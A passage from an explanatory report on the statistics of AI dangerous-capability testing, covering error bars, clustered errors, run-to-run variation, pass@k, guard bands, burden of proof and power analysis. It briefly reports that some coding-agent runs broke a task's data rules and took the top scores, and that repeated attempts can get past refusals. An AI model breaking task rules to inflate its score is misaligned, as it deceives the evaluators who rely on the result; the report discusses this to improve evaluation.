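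Bowyer and colleagues decline to say how many questions a test needs for the usual formula to be safe, because the number depends on the context. A standard has little need for that number, since it could require the better methods for tests of any length. Those methods take almost no computing time and agree with the usual formula on large tests.

### How evaluators report uncertainty

Most published benchmarks come without error bars. Only 16.0% of the 445 papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The team searched the proceedings of six leading conferences from 2018 to 2024, used a language model to screen out unsuitable papers, and had 29 experts review the rest. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers and reached only moderate agreement across all the questions, so the exact percentage is somewhat uncertain.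 The review left out tests that companies released without peer review, so it does not show how often developers calculate error bars for their own dangerous-capability tests.

When AI companies do publish error bars, the bars often show one standard error on either side of the score, according to Arawjo's post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*. Such a bar is about half as wide as a 95% interval and contains the true score only about 68% of the time, but readers tend to treat it as nearly certain to contain the true score.

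If the model in the running example had scored 56%, a bar of one standard error would run from 52.5% to 59.5%. A reader who mistook it for a 95% interval would conclude that the model was below the 60% threshold, but the actual 95% interval would run from about 49% to 63%. In repeated tests, the true score would lie above the one-standard-error bar about 16% of the time, compared with 2.5% for the 95% interval.

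Clear labels would prevent this mistake, but Arawjo found that many charts lack them. METR was an exception and clearly labelled its 95% intervals. Anthropic described the bars on some recent results as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", without saying whether they showed standard errors or confidence intervals. If "within problems" means that Anthropic resampled only a model's answers to the same problems, the bars leave out the variation that comes from which problems the test contains. They would then apply to benchmark accuracy and be too narrow for generalized accuracy.

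## Related questions and run-to-run variation

The standard error of 3.5 points in the running example holds only if the 200 questions are unrelated and the model answers each one once. Many tests contain related questions, which make the error larger. Evaluators can reduce the error by asking each question several times, though the reduction is usually smaller than they might hope.

### Why related questions carry less information

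Suppose the 200 questions come in 40 groups of five, and each group is about one laboratory procedure. A model will probably get most of a group's questions right if it knows the procedure and most of them wrong if it doesn't. Once an evaluator has seen four of the answers, the fifth adds little information. The same is true when several questions share a passage, a codebase or a scenario.

Miller recommends a correction from the social sciences, the clustered standard error:

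clustered standard error = √( SE² + (1 ÷ n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of questions and s̄ is the average score. The sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions i and j in the same group. If a model tends to do well or badly on both questions in a pair, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If scores within a group are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out.

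For groups of equal size there is a simpler version, the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of questions in each group and ρ is the correlation between the scores on two questions from the same group. The design effect multiplies the variance, so the standard error grows by its square root. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, and the standard error rises from 3.5 to 5.2 points. The 200 questions are then about as informative as 91 unrelated ones. The 95% interval widens from 50%–64% to about 47%–67%, and a bare comparison with the threshold would clear a model with a true score of 65% about 15% of the time instead of 6%.

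A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three popular tests. The last column below gives the correlation implied by those results under the design effect formula. It is approximate because the calculation treats the groups as equal in size.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Implied correlation |
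|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 0.5 |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 2,500 | 250 problems, each in ten languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 0.3 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 0.1 |

DROP and RACE-H both consist of questions about passages, but correcting for clustering triples the standard error on one and barely changes it on the other. So a rule could not assume the same correlation for every benchmark. Evaluators would have to record which group each question belongs to and calculate the clustered standard error from the results. Miller suggests reporting the number of groups beside the number of questions.

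Related questions also limit how much a longer test improves precision. Writing more questions about the same 40 procedures is easier than finding new procedures. But with 50 questions about each procedure, or 2,000 in total, the standard error would be 4.4 points at the same correlation, compared with 1.1 points if the questions were unrelated.

### What repeated runs can and cannot reduce

Repeats reduce only one of the two parts of the variance that NIST's regressions separate. Between-question variance, which comes from differences in difficulty, stays the same. Within-question variance, which comes from inconsistent answers, shrinks if the evaluator averages K answers to each question:

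standard error = √( (B + W ÷ K) ÷ n )

where B is the between-question variance and W is the within-question variance. In the running example they add up to 0.57 × 0.43, or about 0.245. The table assumes that a third of this lies within questions. It compares repeating the same 200 questions with spending the same number of answers on new, unrelated ones.

| Answers per question | Total answers | Standard error, same 200 questions | Standard error, every answer on a new question |
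|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |
| 2 | 400 | 3.2 points | 2.5 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 3.0 points | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 2,000 | 2.9 points | 1.1 points |

Even unlimited repeats would leave the error at just under 2.9 points. If the questions also fall into the 40 related groups, ten repeats reduce it only from 5.2 to 4.8 points.

An evaluator who pooled the 2,000 answers from ten repeats and applied the ordinary formula would get a standard error of 1.1 points, which is far too small. Repeated answers to the same question are related, and Miller warns against pooling them this way. The correct method is to average the answers to each question and then calculate the standard error from the 200 averages.

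The share of variance within questions depends on the model and the test. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured it for AI agents, models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out multi-step tasks. They gave agents based on 15 models five attempts at each of the 165 tasks in GAIA, a test for general assistants, and each of 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful attempts. An agent that always succeeds or always fails gets 1, and one that succeeds half the time gets 0.

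An earlier version of the study covered 14 models and 500 benchmark runs. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported consistency scores of 30% to 75% in a post about it, *New Paper*. Those scores were too low because the formula mistakenly gave a zero to every task on which attempts had different outcomes. The corrected scores on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* range from 55% to 87%. Together with the agents' success rates, they imply that roughly a quarter to just over half of the variance lies within tasks. The study also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, so this variation may not disappear as models improve.

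Other results point to a smaller share on the same test. For *HiBayES* (2025), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues gave four models about ten attempts at each GAIA task. On most tasks, the models either passed every attempt or failed every one. The two teams used different models and surrounding software, which may explain the difference.

Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two models than for checking one against a threshold. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, analysed more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that inconsistent answers usually added more noise to a comparison than the choice of questions did. The same questions tend to be hard for similar models, so much of the noise from the choice of questions cancels out when both models take the same test. It does not cancel out when one model is checked against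 a fixed threshold of 60%. Repeated runs would therefore help a developer more with the EU Code's comparison against a reference model than with the running example.

### Where run-to-run variation comes from

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it usually chooses each token at random from a weighted list. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 0, the model always takes the most probable token, so in theory it gives the same answer every time.

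*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports tests of three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. Each model was run with two scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools) and at two temperatures. Each of the twelve combinations was repeated ten times, for 60,000 attempts. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, depending on the combination, and the best and worst of ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the spread.

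The remaining variation comes partly from arithmetic. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. That order can change with the hardware and with how many other requests a server is processing in the same batch. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model outputs.

One different token can change the outcome of a task. In an example from Bjarnason and colleagues, two runs of the same model at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. In one run, the model then looked for a piece of code in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

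Lowering the temperature can also change what the test measures. One of the three models, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at 0. On a dangerous-capability test, a temperature change presented as a way to reduce noise could lower the score by several times the standard error. Miller advises against adjusting the temperature for this purpose, partly because it can turn within-question variance, which repeated runs reduce, into between-question variance, which remains however many times the test is run. For example, a model with a 60% chance of answering one true-or-false question correctly and a 40% chance on another may, at temperature 0, always get the first right and the second wrong.

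Agents' results also vary with their environment. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each, with the same data, instructions, budget and type of machine. Runs of a typical combination had a standard deviation of 0.0107 on the study's accuracy measure, while the averages of the six combinations differed by at most 0.0095. The models ran on hosted services, whose software, load and routing can change without notice, so the spread includes the effects of any such changes. A regulator that repeated a developer's test through a hosted service would have the same problem.

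Automated graders are another source of noise, because many tests use a language model to mark answers and it may mark the same answer differently the second time. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests agents that use tools and images, measured the grader's noise separately. Repeating the whole test three times gave standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points for two models. Marking one fixed set of transcripts three times gave 0.95 and 0.79 points, so the grader alone produced a similar spread. Evaluators can reduce this noise by marking each answer several times. A method from the AI Security Institute, described in *LLM judges on trial*, also estimates the reliability of graders as part of the main analysis.

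Run-to-run variation can also be small. The technical report *Jais 3* (2026), on a family of Arabic-centred language models, gives results from three runs per benchmark, with graders set to temperature 0. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point. Large benchmarks had standard deviations of 0.2 points or less, but the standard deviation on one test, AA-LCR-Ar, averaged 3.1 points.

However, three runs give only a rough idea of the spread. If the real standard deviation is one point, an estimate from three runs could easily fall between 0.2 and 1.9 points. Wang recommends calculating the variance for each question and then averaging, instead of comparing a few overall scores. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the variance of this estimate was about 500 times smaller. This method works only if evaluators keep the result of every question in every run.

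Training also involves chance. Developers start training from random numbers set by a "seed", and a different seed produces a somewhat different model. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned one model 2,100 times with different seeds and found substantial differences. The effect depends on the test. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed and found more significant differences than chance would explain on one benchmark, but fewer on another.

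### Estimating the parts together

The clustered formula handles one level of grouping, but a test may have several, such as attempts within tasks, tasks within topics and topics within domains. Hierarchical models estimate all the levels at once. In HiBayES, the AI Security Institute's software for fitting these models, each task has its own success rate, rates within a topic vary around a topic average, and topic averages vary around a wider average. The software finds the combinations of these values that best fit the results and reports a range for each value.

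A hierarchical model uses results from similar tasks to help estimate the success rate on each one. If an AI model attempts a task only twice and passes both times, its raw success rate is 100%. Two attempts are weak evidence, so the hierarchical model moves that estimate towards the average for similar tasks. This adjustment, known as partial pooling, is larger when there is less data. It is useful for agent tests, where a single attempt can cost hundreds of dollars.

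*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares a hierarchical model with simpler methods. Methods that ignored the grouping gave biased results. A bootstrap that resampled whole groups accounted for the grouping, but its estimates changed considerably with the amount of data. On an agent test, the hierarchical model's estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

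Hierarchical models have drawbacks for regulation. Evaluators must choose prior distributions and the model's structure, and checking that the calculation has worked takes expertise. Luettgau and colleagues respond that these choices are at least explicit, so others can criticise them. Partial pooling could also understate a dangerous capability. If an AI model is unusually good at one kind of attack and poor at ten others, pooling may pull the high estimate down towards the rest.

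The choice of structure can change the headline score. In one of Luettgau and colleagues' examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. A plain average would be about 78%, because most of the questions are about reasoning. HiBayES estimated overall performance at roughly two-thirds, midway between the two domains. The weighting alone would therefore determine which side of a 70% threshold the score fell on, so a rule would have to specify the weights and the statistical model before the test.

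### Which variation belongs in a regulatory error bar

An error bar for a danger threshold should cover whatever could change if another competent evaluator tested the same model. That includes the choice of questions, the sampled answers, the hardware, the agent's environment and the grader. The error bar should leave out variation between training seeds, because the regulatory duty applies to one trained model. A new seed would produce a different model, which would need its own test.

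When questions come in groups, the error bar should depend on whether evaluators fixed the groups or sampled them. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* describes a test built on 15 mobile apps. To calculate the interval, its method gives each app equal weight and keeps the same 15 apps, but repeatedly resamples the scenarios and attempts within them. This makes sense if evaluators only want to know about performance on those 15 apps. Similarly, if a law named eight types of cyberattack and required a test of each, the choice of types would add no chance error. But if evaluators picked 40 laboratory procedures out of thousands, another evaluator would probably pick others, and the error bar should include that variation.

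In March 2026, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* urged NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement of its testing guidelines instead of an optional setting. The researchers argued that repeated runs show whether an agent always fails the same tasks or fails unpredictably, which a single run cannot show.

The case for repeated runs is weaker when the threshold is on average performance, because the ordinary formula already covers both parts of the variance after a single run. It doesn't cover a disturbance that affects a whole run, such as an overloaded server that makes an agent time out on dozens of tasks. A few runs on different days could expose that, and would probably be a better use of money than ten runs in one afternoon.

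### Average, best or worst performance

A duty could also attach to something other than the average. Researchers use pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k for the chance that all k succeed. If an agent makes m attempts at a task and c of them succeed, evaluators can estimate pass@k as

1 − C(m − c, k) ÷ C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. They then average the result over all tasks.

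The choice can reverse the verdict. In the running example, the model always gets 104 questions right and has an even chance on each of 20 others. With five attempts per question, it gets about 62% of the questions right at least once, which is above the threshold, but about 52% right every time, which is below it. The gap can be much larger for real agents. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, DeepSWE-preview with one scaffold solved 34.4% of tasks on average, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five.

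The draft NIST guidelines, as quoted in the Princeton comment, state that "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior". For misuse, the best of several attempts is the better measure if the user can easily try again and recognise a success. Someone looking for a software flaw on their own computer can do both. A novice following instructions for a biological agent may not be able to tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so the average across attempts is more relevant.

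Failed attempts can also have consequences. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* argues against pass@k for agents that operate apps, because each attempt changes the state of the app. Similarly, an attacker's failed attempt inside a live network may alert the defenders.

The same paper shows how best-of-several scores (pass@k) can mislead when a test never varies. The researchers recorded a leading model's successful attempts and replayed the clicks and keystrokes with a script, without using any information from the screen. On one fixed test, the script scored 71.1% and the model scored 70.6%. On tasks with varied data and layouts, the script scored 6.9% and the model scored 45.7%. The researchers also prove that, in a fixed environment, such a script's expected score equals the original agent's pass@k. That makes pass@k a poor guide to general skill, but it may still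 indicate danger if an attack that worked once would work again on many identical systems.

High scores also need checking for cheating. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's study, ten of the 312 runs of the six combinations broke the task's data rules, including the seven that scored highest. Without those ten, the best score fell from 0.829 to 0.770. A best-of-several rule tends to select such runs, so evaluators would have to exclude them before applying it.

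Safeguards should be measured by whether they work every time. If a model refuses a dangerous request 95% of the time and each attempt is independent, a user who tries ten times has about a 40% chance of getting an answer at least once. The average refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of protection against a persistent user.

A rule that uses several attempts must set their number in advance, because pass@k rises with every extra attempt. In the running example, the score is 59.5% with two attempts and almost 61% with three. The threshold also has to match the measure, because a model that averages 60% per attempt has quite different ability from one that answers 60% of questions correctly at least once in five attempts.

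## Decision rules, burden of proof and safety margins

An error bar shows how uncertain a score is, and a decision rule determines what to do about that uncertainty. The rule is fixed before the test and covers scores whose confidence interval includes the threshold, such as the 57% in the running example. It also assigns the burden of proof, by requiring either the regulator to show that a model has reached the threshold or the developer to show that it hasn't.

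### Three rules for one score

A model passes a bare comparison if it scores below 60%, which means 119 or fewer correct answers out of 200. The model in the example got 114, so it passes.

If the regulator bears the burden of proof, the developer must provide safeguards only when the score is too high to be plausible for a model below the threshold. A model with a true score just under 60% gets 132 or more answers right slightly less than 5% of the time. A rule that limits false alarms to 5% would therefore require safeguards only from 132 correct answers, or 66%. The evaluated model also passes under this rule, by a much wider margin.

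If the developer bears the burden of proof, the rule is a rule-out test. A model with a true score of exactly 60% gets 108 or fewer answers right (54%) slightly less than 5% of the time, so a rule that limits false clearance to 5% clears a model only if it gets 108 or fewer right. The model in the example got 114 right, so it fails. Evaluators can reach the same verdict by calculating a one-sided 95% upper limit for the true score and clearing the model only if that limit is below 60%. For this model, the limit is about 63%.

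*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a similar choice for studies of how much a model helps people. Developers may check that the average effect is below the threshold, or that the upper end of its confidence interval is.

The table shows how often each rule would clear models with different true scores, assuming 200 unrelated questions.

| True score | Bare comparison (clears at 119 or fewer) | Burden on the regulator (clears at 131 or fewer) | Rule-out test (clears at 108 or fewer) |
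|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 99% | over 99% | 89% |
| 54% | 95% | over 99% | 53% |
| 57% | 78% | 99% | 22% |
| 60% | 47% | 95% | 5% |
| 63% | 17% | 79% | 0.5% |
| 66% | 3% | 47% | under 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.1% | 10% | under 0.1% |

An operating characteristic curve plots the chance of clearance against the true score. All three rules give a curve that starts near 100% for weak models, drops steeply around the cut-off and flattens out near zero for strong ones. The curves have almost the same shape and lie about six points apart. Changing the burden of proof shifts the curve sideways, reducing one kind of error but increasing the other. A more precise test makes the curve steeper, which can reduce both.

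If the questions come in related groups, a rule-out test needs a lower cut-off. With the design effect of 2.2 from the earlier example of 40 laboratory procedures, a test at the 5% level should clear a model only if it gives about 103 correct answers or fewer. An evaluator who kept the cut-off at 108 would clear a model with a true score of 60% about 13% of the time.

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, proposes a rule-out test for certifying AI systems in use. If the limit is a 5% failure rate and the audit covers 400 cases, the system passes with 11 failures or fewer, an observed rate of 2.75%. That keeps the chance of certifying a system at or above the limit to no more than 2.5%. A system that really fails 2% of the time would still pass about 89% of the time. deVadoss contrasts this with the conformity assessment that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, which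 specifies no level of confidence.

### Guard bands in measurement science

Laboratories have long faced the same problem, because measurements of a grocery scale or a waste water sample can also fall close to a legal limit. The standard guidance is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), written by an international committee on measurement and republished by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML). It distinguishes the legal limit from the "acceptance limit", the reading at which a laboratory accepts an item. The gap between them is the guard band. "Consumer's risk" is the chance of accepting an item that breaks the legal limit, and "producer's risk" is the chance of rejecting one that meets it. For a danger threshold, these correspond to false clearance and false alarm.

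The guide calls a bare comparison simple acceptance, or "shared risk", because both sides bear the consequences of mistakes. Laboratories that use this rule usually cap the measurement uncertainty first. When officials verify measuring instruments, for example, twice the standard error may have to be no more than a third of the largest error allowed. The EU's Code of Practice sets no such cap for AI tests.

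A rule-out test is a form of guarded acceptance, in which the acceptance limit is stricter than the legal one. One international standard for machined parts uses a default guard band of two standard errors, which keeps the chance that an accepted part breaks the limit to at most 2.3%. In the running example, that would put the acceptance limit at about 53%.

Guarded rejection works the other way and suits cases where officials want clear evidence before they penalise someone. For example, if a radar's standard error is 2% of the speed, police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver exceeded 100 km/h should issue a ticket only when the radar reads 107 km/h or more. A regulator could reasonably use a rule-out test to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards, since these are a precaution, which is a reason to place the burden of proof on the developer. It could then use guarded rejection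 to decide whether to fine a developer that released a model without those safeguards, since a fine is a penalty.

Guarded acceptance means rejecting some good items. OIML gives the example of a factory where 10% of resistors are out of tolerance. Using a narrow guard band, the factory accepts 84 out of every 100, and only one of those is out of tolerance. But seven of the 16 it rejects (44%) are within tolerance.

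These proportions depend on how many items lie near the limit, so a factory can choose its guard band from average results over thousands of parts. The laboratory accreditation body ILAC notes in its *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019) that an average false-acceptance rate of 2% can still mean a risk close to 50% for an individual item near the limit. A regulator that assesses a handful of powerful models a year cannot rely on averages as a factory can, and has good reason to limit the risk of error for each model.

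AI researchers have begun to use guard bands. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) applies one in deciding whether to deploy a system tested underground. Random guessing would produce one kind of error in 55.8% of predictions, and the rule allows at most half that rate, 27.9%. The rule is clear, but the guard band is a round fraction of the chance rate and does not depend on the size of the measurement error.

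### An inconclusive verdict

ILAC also describes a rule with four verdicts: pass, conditional pass, conditional fail and fail. With a guard band of two standard errors on each side of the threshold, a model in the running example would pass with a score below about 53% and fail with a score above about 67%. It would get a conditional pass between 53% and 60%, for example at 57%, and a conditional fail between 60% and 67%.

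BSI's *Statistical methods guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements* explicitly gives no rules for acting on an inconclusive result. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* proposes more testing with a larger sample when an interval overlaps the threshold. This is sensible if the rule accounts for the extra chance of error from analysing the data a second time.

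More testing may still leave the result unclear, and the developer will eventually run out of money, test questions or time before the planned release. The regulator then needs a default decision, which again depends on who bears the burden of proof. An inconclusive verdict could also lead to something between full approval and refusal, such as a limited release with temporary safeguards while the developer collects more evidence.

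ILAC expects laboratories and their customers to agree on the decision rule before any measurement, because the same reading can pass with one guard band and fail with a wider one. The case for agreeing in advance is at least as strong in AI testing, where the developer often runs the test, chooses the margin and pays for the safeguards.

### Deriving the cut-off from costs

A 5% limit on false clearance is a convention. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the required strength of evidence from the costs of the two errors instead. Let P be the probability, given the test result, that the model is dangerous. Clearing it has an expected cost of P times the cost of a false clearance, and holding it back has an expected cost of (1 − P) times the cost of a false alarm. Clearing the model is therefore the better choice only if

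P ÷ (1 − P) ≤ 1 ÷ L

where L is the cost of a false clearance divided by the cost of a false alarm. If a false clearance is 100 times as costly, the odds that the model is dangerous must be no higher than 1 to 100, or a probability of about 1%.

The odds that a model is dangerous after a test equal the odds beforehand multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is safe. The likelihood ratio must therefore be at most 1 ÷ (L × prior odds). In Kaur's example, the prior odds are even and L is 100, so the result must be at least 100 times as probable from a safe model as from a dangerous one.

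The same reasoning gives the cut-offs in the table for the running example. They assume that all true scores are equally plausible before the test, and a model counts as dangerous if its true score is 60% or more.

| Cost of a false clearance relative to a false alarm | Most correct answers (of 200) that justify clearance |
|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 114 (57%) |
| 20 to 1 | 108 (54%) |
| 100 to 1 | 103 (51.5%) |
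| 1,000 to 1 | 98 (49%) |

A model that gets 114 answers right has about a 19% chance of being at or above the threshold. Clearing it makes sense only if a false clearance is no more than about four times as harmful as a false alarm. Using a rule-out test at 5% amounts to assuming that a false clearance is roughly 20 times as harmful, while simply comparing the score with the threshold amounts to assuming that the two errors are about equally harmful.

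Critics can fairly object that nobody knows the real ratio of the cost of a false clearance to the cost of unnecessary safeguards. A false clearance does not usually lead to a disaster, so its expected cost is the harm a disaster would do multiplied by the added chance of one. Suppose unnecessary safeguards would cost $5 million, and clearing a dangerous model would add a 1% chance of an attack that does $1 billion in damage. The expected harm is $10 million, the ratio is 2 to 1, and a score of 57% is good enough to pass. If the added chance is 10%, the ratio is 20 to 1 and a model with the same score fails. Reasonable people could disagree about which estimate is closer to the truth.

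However, raising the ratio from 20 to 1,000 moves the cut-off by only ten questions, so a regulator needs the right order of magnitude more than an exact figure. Every cut-off implies some ratio, so a regulator who declines to estimate one is still making that judgement. The prior odds also matter. A developer who persuades the regulator that the odds of danger are 1 to 10 instead of even needs evidence only a tenth as strong. A rule based on costs should therefore fix both the ratio and the prior odds in advance.

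*Governance-as-Code* (2026) takes this approach to the AI Act's requirement for an "appropriate" level of robustness. Providers declare how robust their system is and how much deterioration they will tolerate, and justify both figures. The pass mark is the declared robustness minus the tolerated deterioration, but it cannot fall below a minimum for the field. The choice remains subjective, but an auditor can see and challenge it.

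Decision rules should also account for the losses that false alarms cause. deVadoss shows that a measure which counts only a system's failures will always favour replacing it with a more reliable fallback, however expensive. A regulator judged only on AI incidents would have a similar incentive to make its cut-offs too strict.

### Small tests and false alarms

A short rule-out test is harder to pass than a long one, even for a safe model. The table compares tests of three lengths, again with unrelated questions and a 5% limit on false clearance.

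| Questions | Rule-out cut-off | Rule-out test: chance of clearing a model with a true score of 57% | Bare comparison: chance of clearing a model with a true score of 62% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 (35%) | 4% | 33% |
| 200 | 108 (54%) | 22% | 26% |
| 2,000 | 1,163 (58.2%) | 86% | 3% |

A developer whose model is at 57% could reasonably complain that the 200-question test would flag it nearly four times out of five. But the developer can raise the chance of clearance from 22% to 86% by moving to 2,000 questions, so the rule-out test gives developers of safe models a reason to gather better evidence. Under a bare comparison, a developer whose model is at 62% has the best chance of passing with the shortest test, so developers of dangerous models benefit from keeping the evidence weak.

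This incentive works only if developers can get more evidence. Experts have to write many of the questions, related questions add little evidence, and a small company may not be able to afford thousands. A model at 59.5% would need an enormous test. The expense is easiest to justify when a false clearance could do serious harm. For a minor duty, such as an extra page of documentation, a bare comparison of the score with the threshold may be good enough.

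An alternative is to use the same margin for everyone. ILAC describes how the World Anti-Doping Agency calculates a fixed guard band from the largest uncertainty it accepts, so athletes face the same limit whichever laboratory tests them. A fixed margin would be more predictable for developers, but it also needs a cap on uncertainty. With a fixed margin of six points and no cap, a 20-question test would clear a model with a true score of 60% about 24% of the time.

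### Who chooses the margin

If a legislature sets a danger threshold at 60%, a regulator can require safeguards for every model that scores above 54% without changing the law, though developers could argue otherwise. The threshold still applies to the true score, and a model must score 54% or lower on this particular test to show that its true score is below 60%. On a longer test, the cut-off would be closer to 60%.

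The reply is correct but incomplete, because the choice of decision rule changes how many developers are subject to the duty. OIML calls acceptance limits "business or policy decisions" and leaves the choice outside the scope of its guide. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) describes the acceptance threshold as the most evidently "techno-normative" part of evaluating performance, meaning that it combines a technical question with a value judgement. The safety margin also combines the two. Comparing the result with the threshold without a margin is no more democratic, since this also reflects a view about which errors matter, and legislators who have not discussed error rates have not approved that view either.

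The law, or a public rule made under it, should state the maximum rate of false clearance. Statisticians can then calculate the cut-off for each test. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* argues that industry should not set risk tolerances alone, and cites a survey in which between 51% and 78% of experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds. The rule should also state whether the threshold already includes a margin. ILAC notes that many published limits do, and adding a second guard band to one of these would make the test stricter than intended.

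### Claims that a model is no more capable than another

Developers sometimes compare a new model with an existing one instead of with a fixed threshold, as in the EU Code's exemption for models "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A common mistake is to test both models, find no statistically significant difference and conclude that they are equally capable. Suppose the reference model gets 8 of 20 questions right and the new one gets 13. The new model is 25 percentage points ahead, but the difference is not significant with so few questions, and a developer could make almost any two models appear equal by shortening the test enough.

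A non-inferiority test is the right tool for checking that a new model is not more dangerous than a reference model by more than a set margin. Medical researchers use it to check that a new treatment is not worse than an existing one by more than a stated margin. For a dangerous capability, "worse" means more capable. The evaluator sets the margin in advance and clears the new model only if the upper confidence limit for its lead over the reference model is below that margin. An equivalence test also checks that the new model isn't much less capable, which is unnecessary here. The burden of proof is the same as in a rule-out test, and a short test makes it harder to clear the new model.

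Suppose the margin is five points and each model answers a separate set of 200 questions. The standard error of the difference is about five points, so the new model would have to score about three points below the reference to pass at the 5% level. A model as capable as the reference would pass only about 26% of the time. Giving both models the same questions would make the comparison more precise.

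A margin of zero would be impractical because an equally capable model would almost never pass. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* adds that if every detectable increase counted as intolerable, developers would have reason to avoid sensitive measurements. The margin should therefore be the smallest increase that would matter in practice. Experts on the particular risk are better placed than statisticians to judge how large that is.

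The choice of baseline matters as much as the margin. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that developers use different baselines, including human performance. If each new model becomes the baseline for the next, small increases add up. With a margin of three points, four successive models could each pass even though the last scores 12 points above the original.

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, addresses the same problem in agents that modify their own prompts and tools. Each update must pass non-inferiority tests against a fixed reference, with margins set in advance, so that a series of small changes cannot gradually erode an important ability. If the operator replaces the reference, a further test compares the old and new references and adds any possible loss to a running total. Lonkar has not tried the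 method on a real agent. For dangerous capabilities, a regulator could keep a similar running total of possible gains and refuse the comparison once the total exceeded a fixed limit. The developer would then have to test the new model directly against the threshold.

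## Statistical power and the limits of a clean result

A developer who tests a model directly against a threshold has to decide how many questions to ask. The 200-question rule-out test clears a model with a true score of 55% only about 42% of the time, so its power at that score is about 42%. In a power analysis, the evaluator picks the power they want, usually 80%, and calculates how many questions will provide it.

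### How many questions a rule-out test needs

The cut-off has to be far enough below the threshold that a model at the threshold rarely passes, and far enough above the evaluated model's true score that this model usually does. Both distances are multiples of the standard error, and together they must fit into the gap between the true score and the threshold. Solving for the number of questions gives

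n = ( z₁√(T(1 − T)) + z₂√(p(1 − p)) )² ÷ (T − p)²

where T is the threshold and p is the true score. The value of z₁ is 1.645 for a 5% limit on false clearance, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. With a threshold of 60% and a true score of 55%, the large bracket is 1.645 × 0.490 + 0.84 × 0.497, or about 1.22. Its square is 1.50, and dividing by 0.05² gives 600 questions.

The last column of the table applies the design effect of 2.2 from the example of laboratory procedures.

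| True score | Gap to the threshold | Unrelated questions for 80% power | Questions in groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 points | 150 | 330 |
| 55% | 5 points | 600 | 1,320 |
| 57% | 3 points | 1,660 | 3,650 |
| 58% | 2 points | 3,700 | 8,200 |
| 59% | 1 point | 14,900 | 32,700 |

The numerator hardly changes from row to row, so the differences in the number of questions needed come almost entirely from the gap. Because the formula squares the gap, halving it quadruples the number of questions. Raising the power has a smaller effect. For a true score of 55%, going from 80% to 95% power takes about 1,055 questions instead of 600.

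The figures for grouped questions apply only if the evaluator keeps adding new procedures. A test of 1,320 questions in groups of five needs 264 procedures. With only 40, the chance of clearing a model with a true score of 55% never exceeds about 32%, however many questions the evaluator writes about each procedure. Repeated runs help a little. If a third of the variance lies within questions, asking each question ten times reduces the number of questions needed from 600 to 420, but requires 4,200 answers.

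The formula also requires the true score, which is what the test is meant to measure. Evaluators can guess it from an earlier model or a small pilot test, but a wrong guess can leave the test with too little power. If they plan for 55% and ask 600 questions, but the true score is 57%, the power is about 44%. Rules that let a test stop early can save questions when the guess was too pessimistic.

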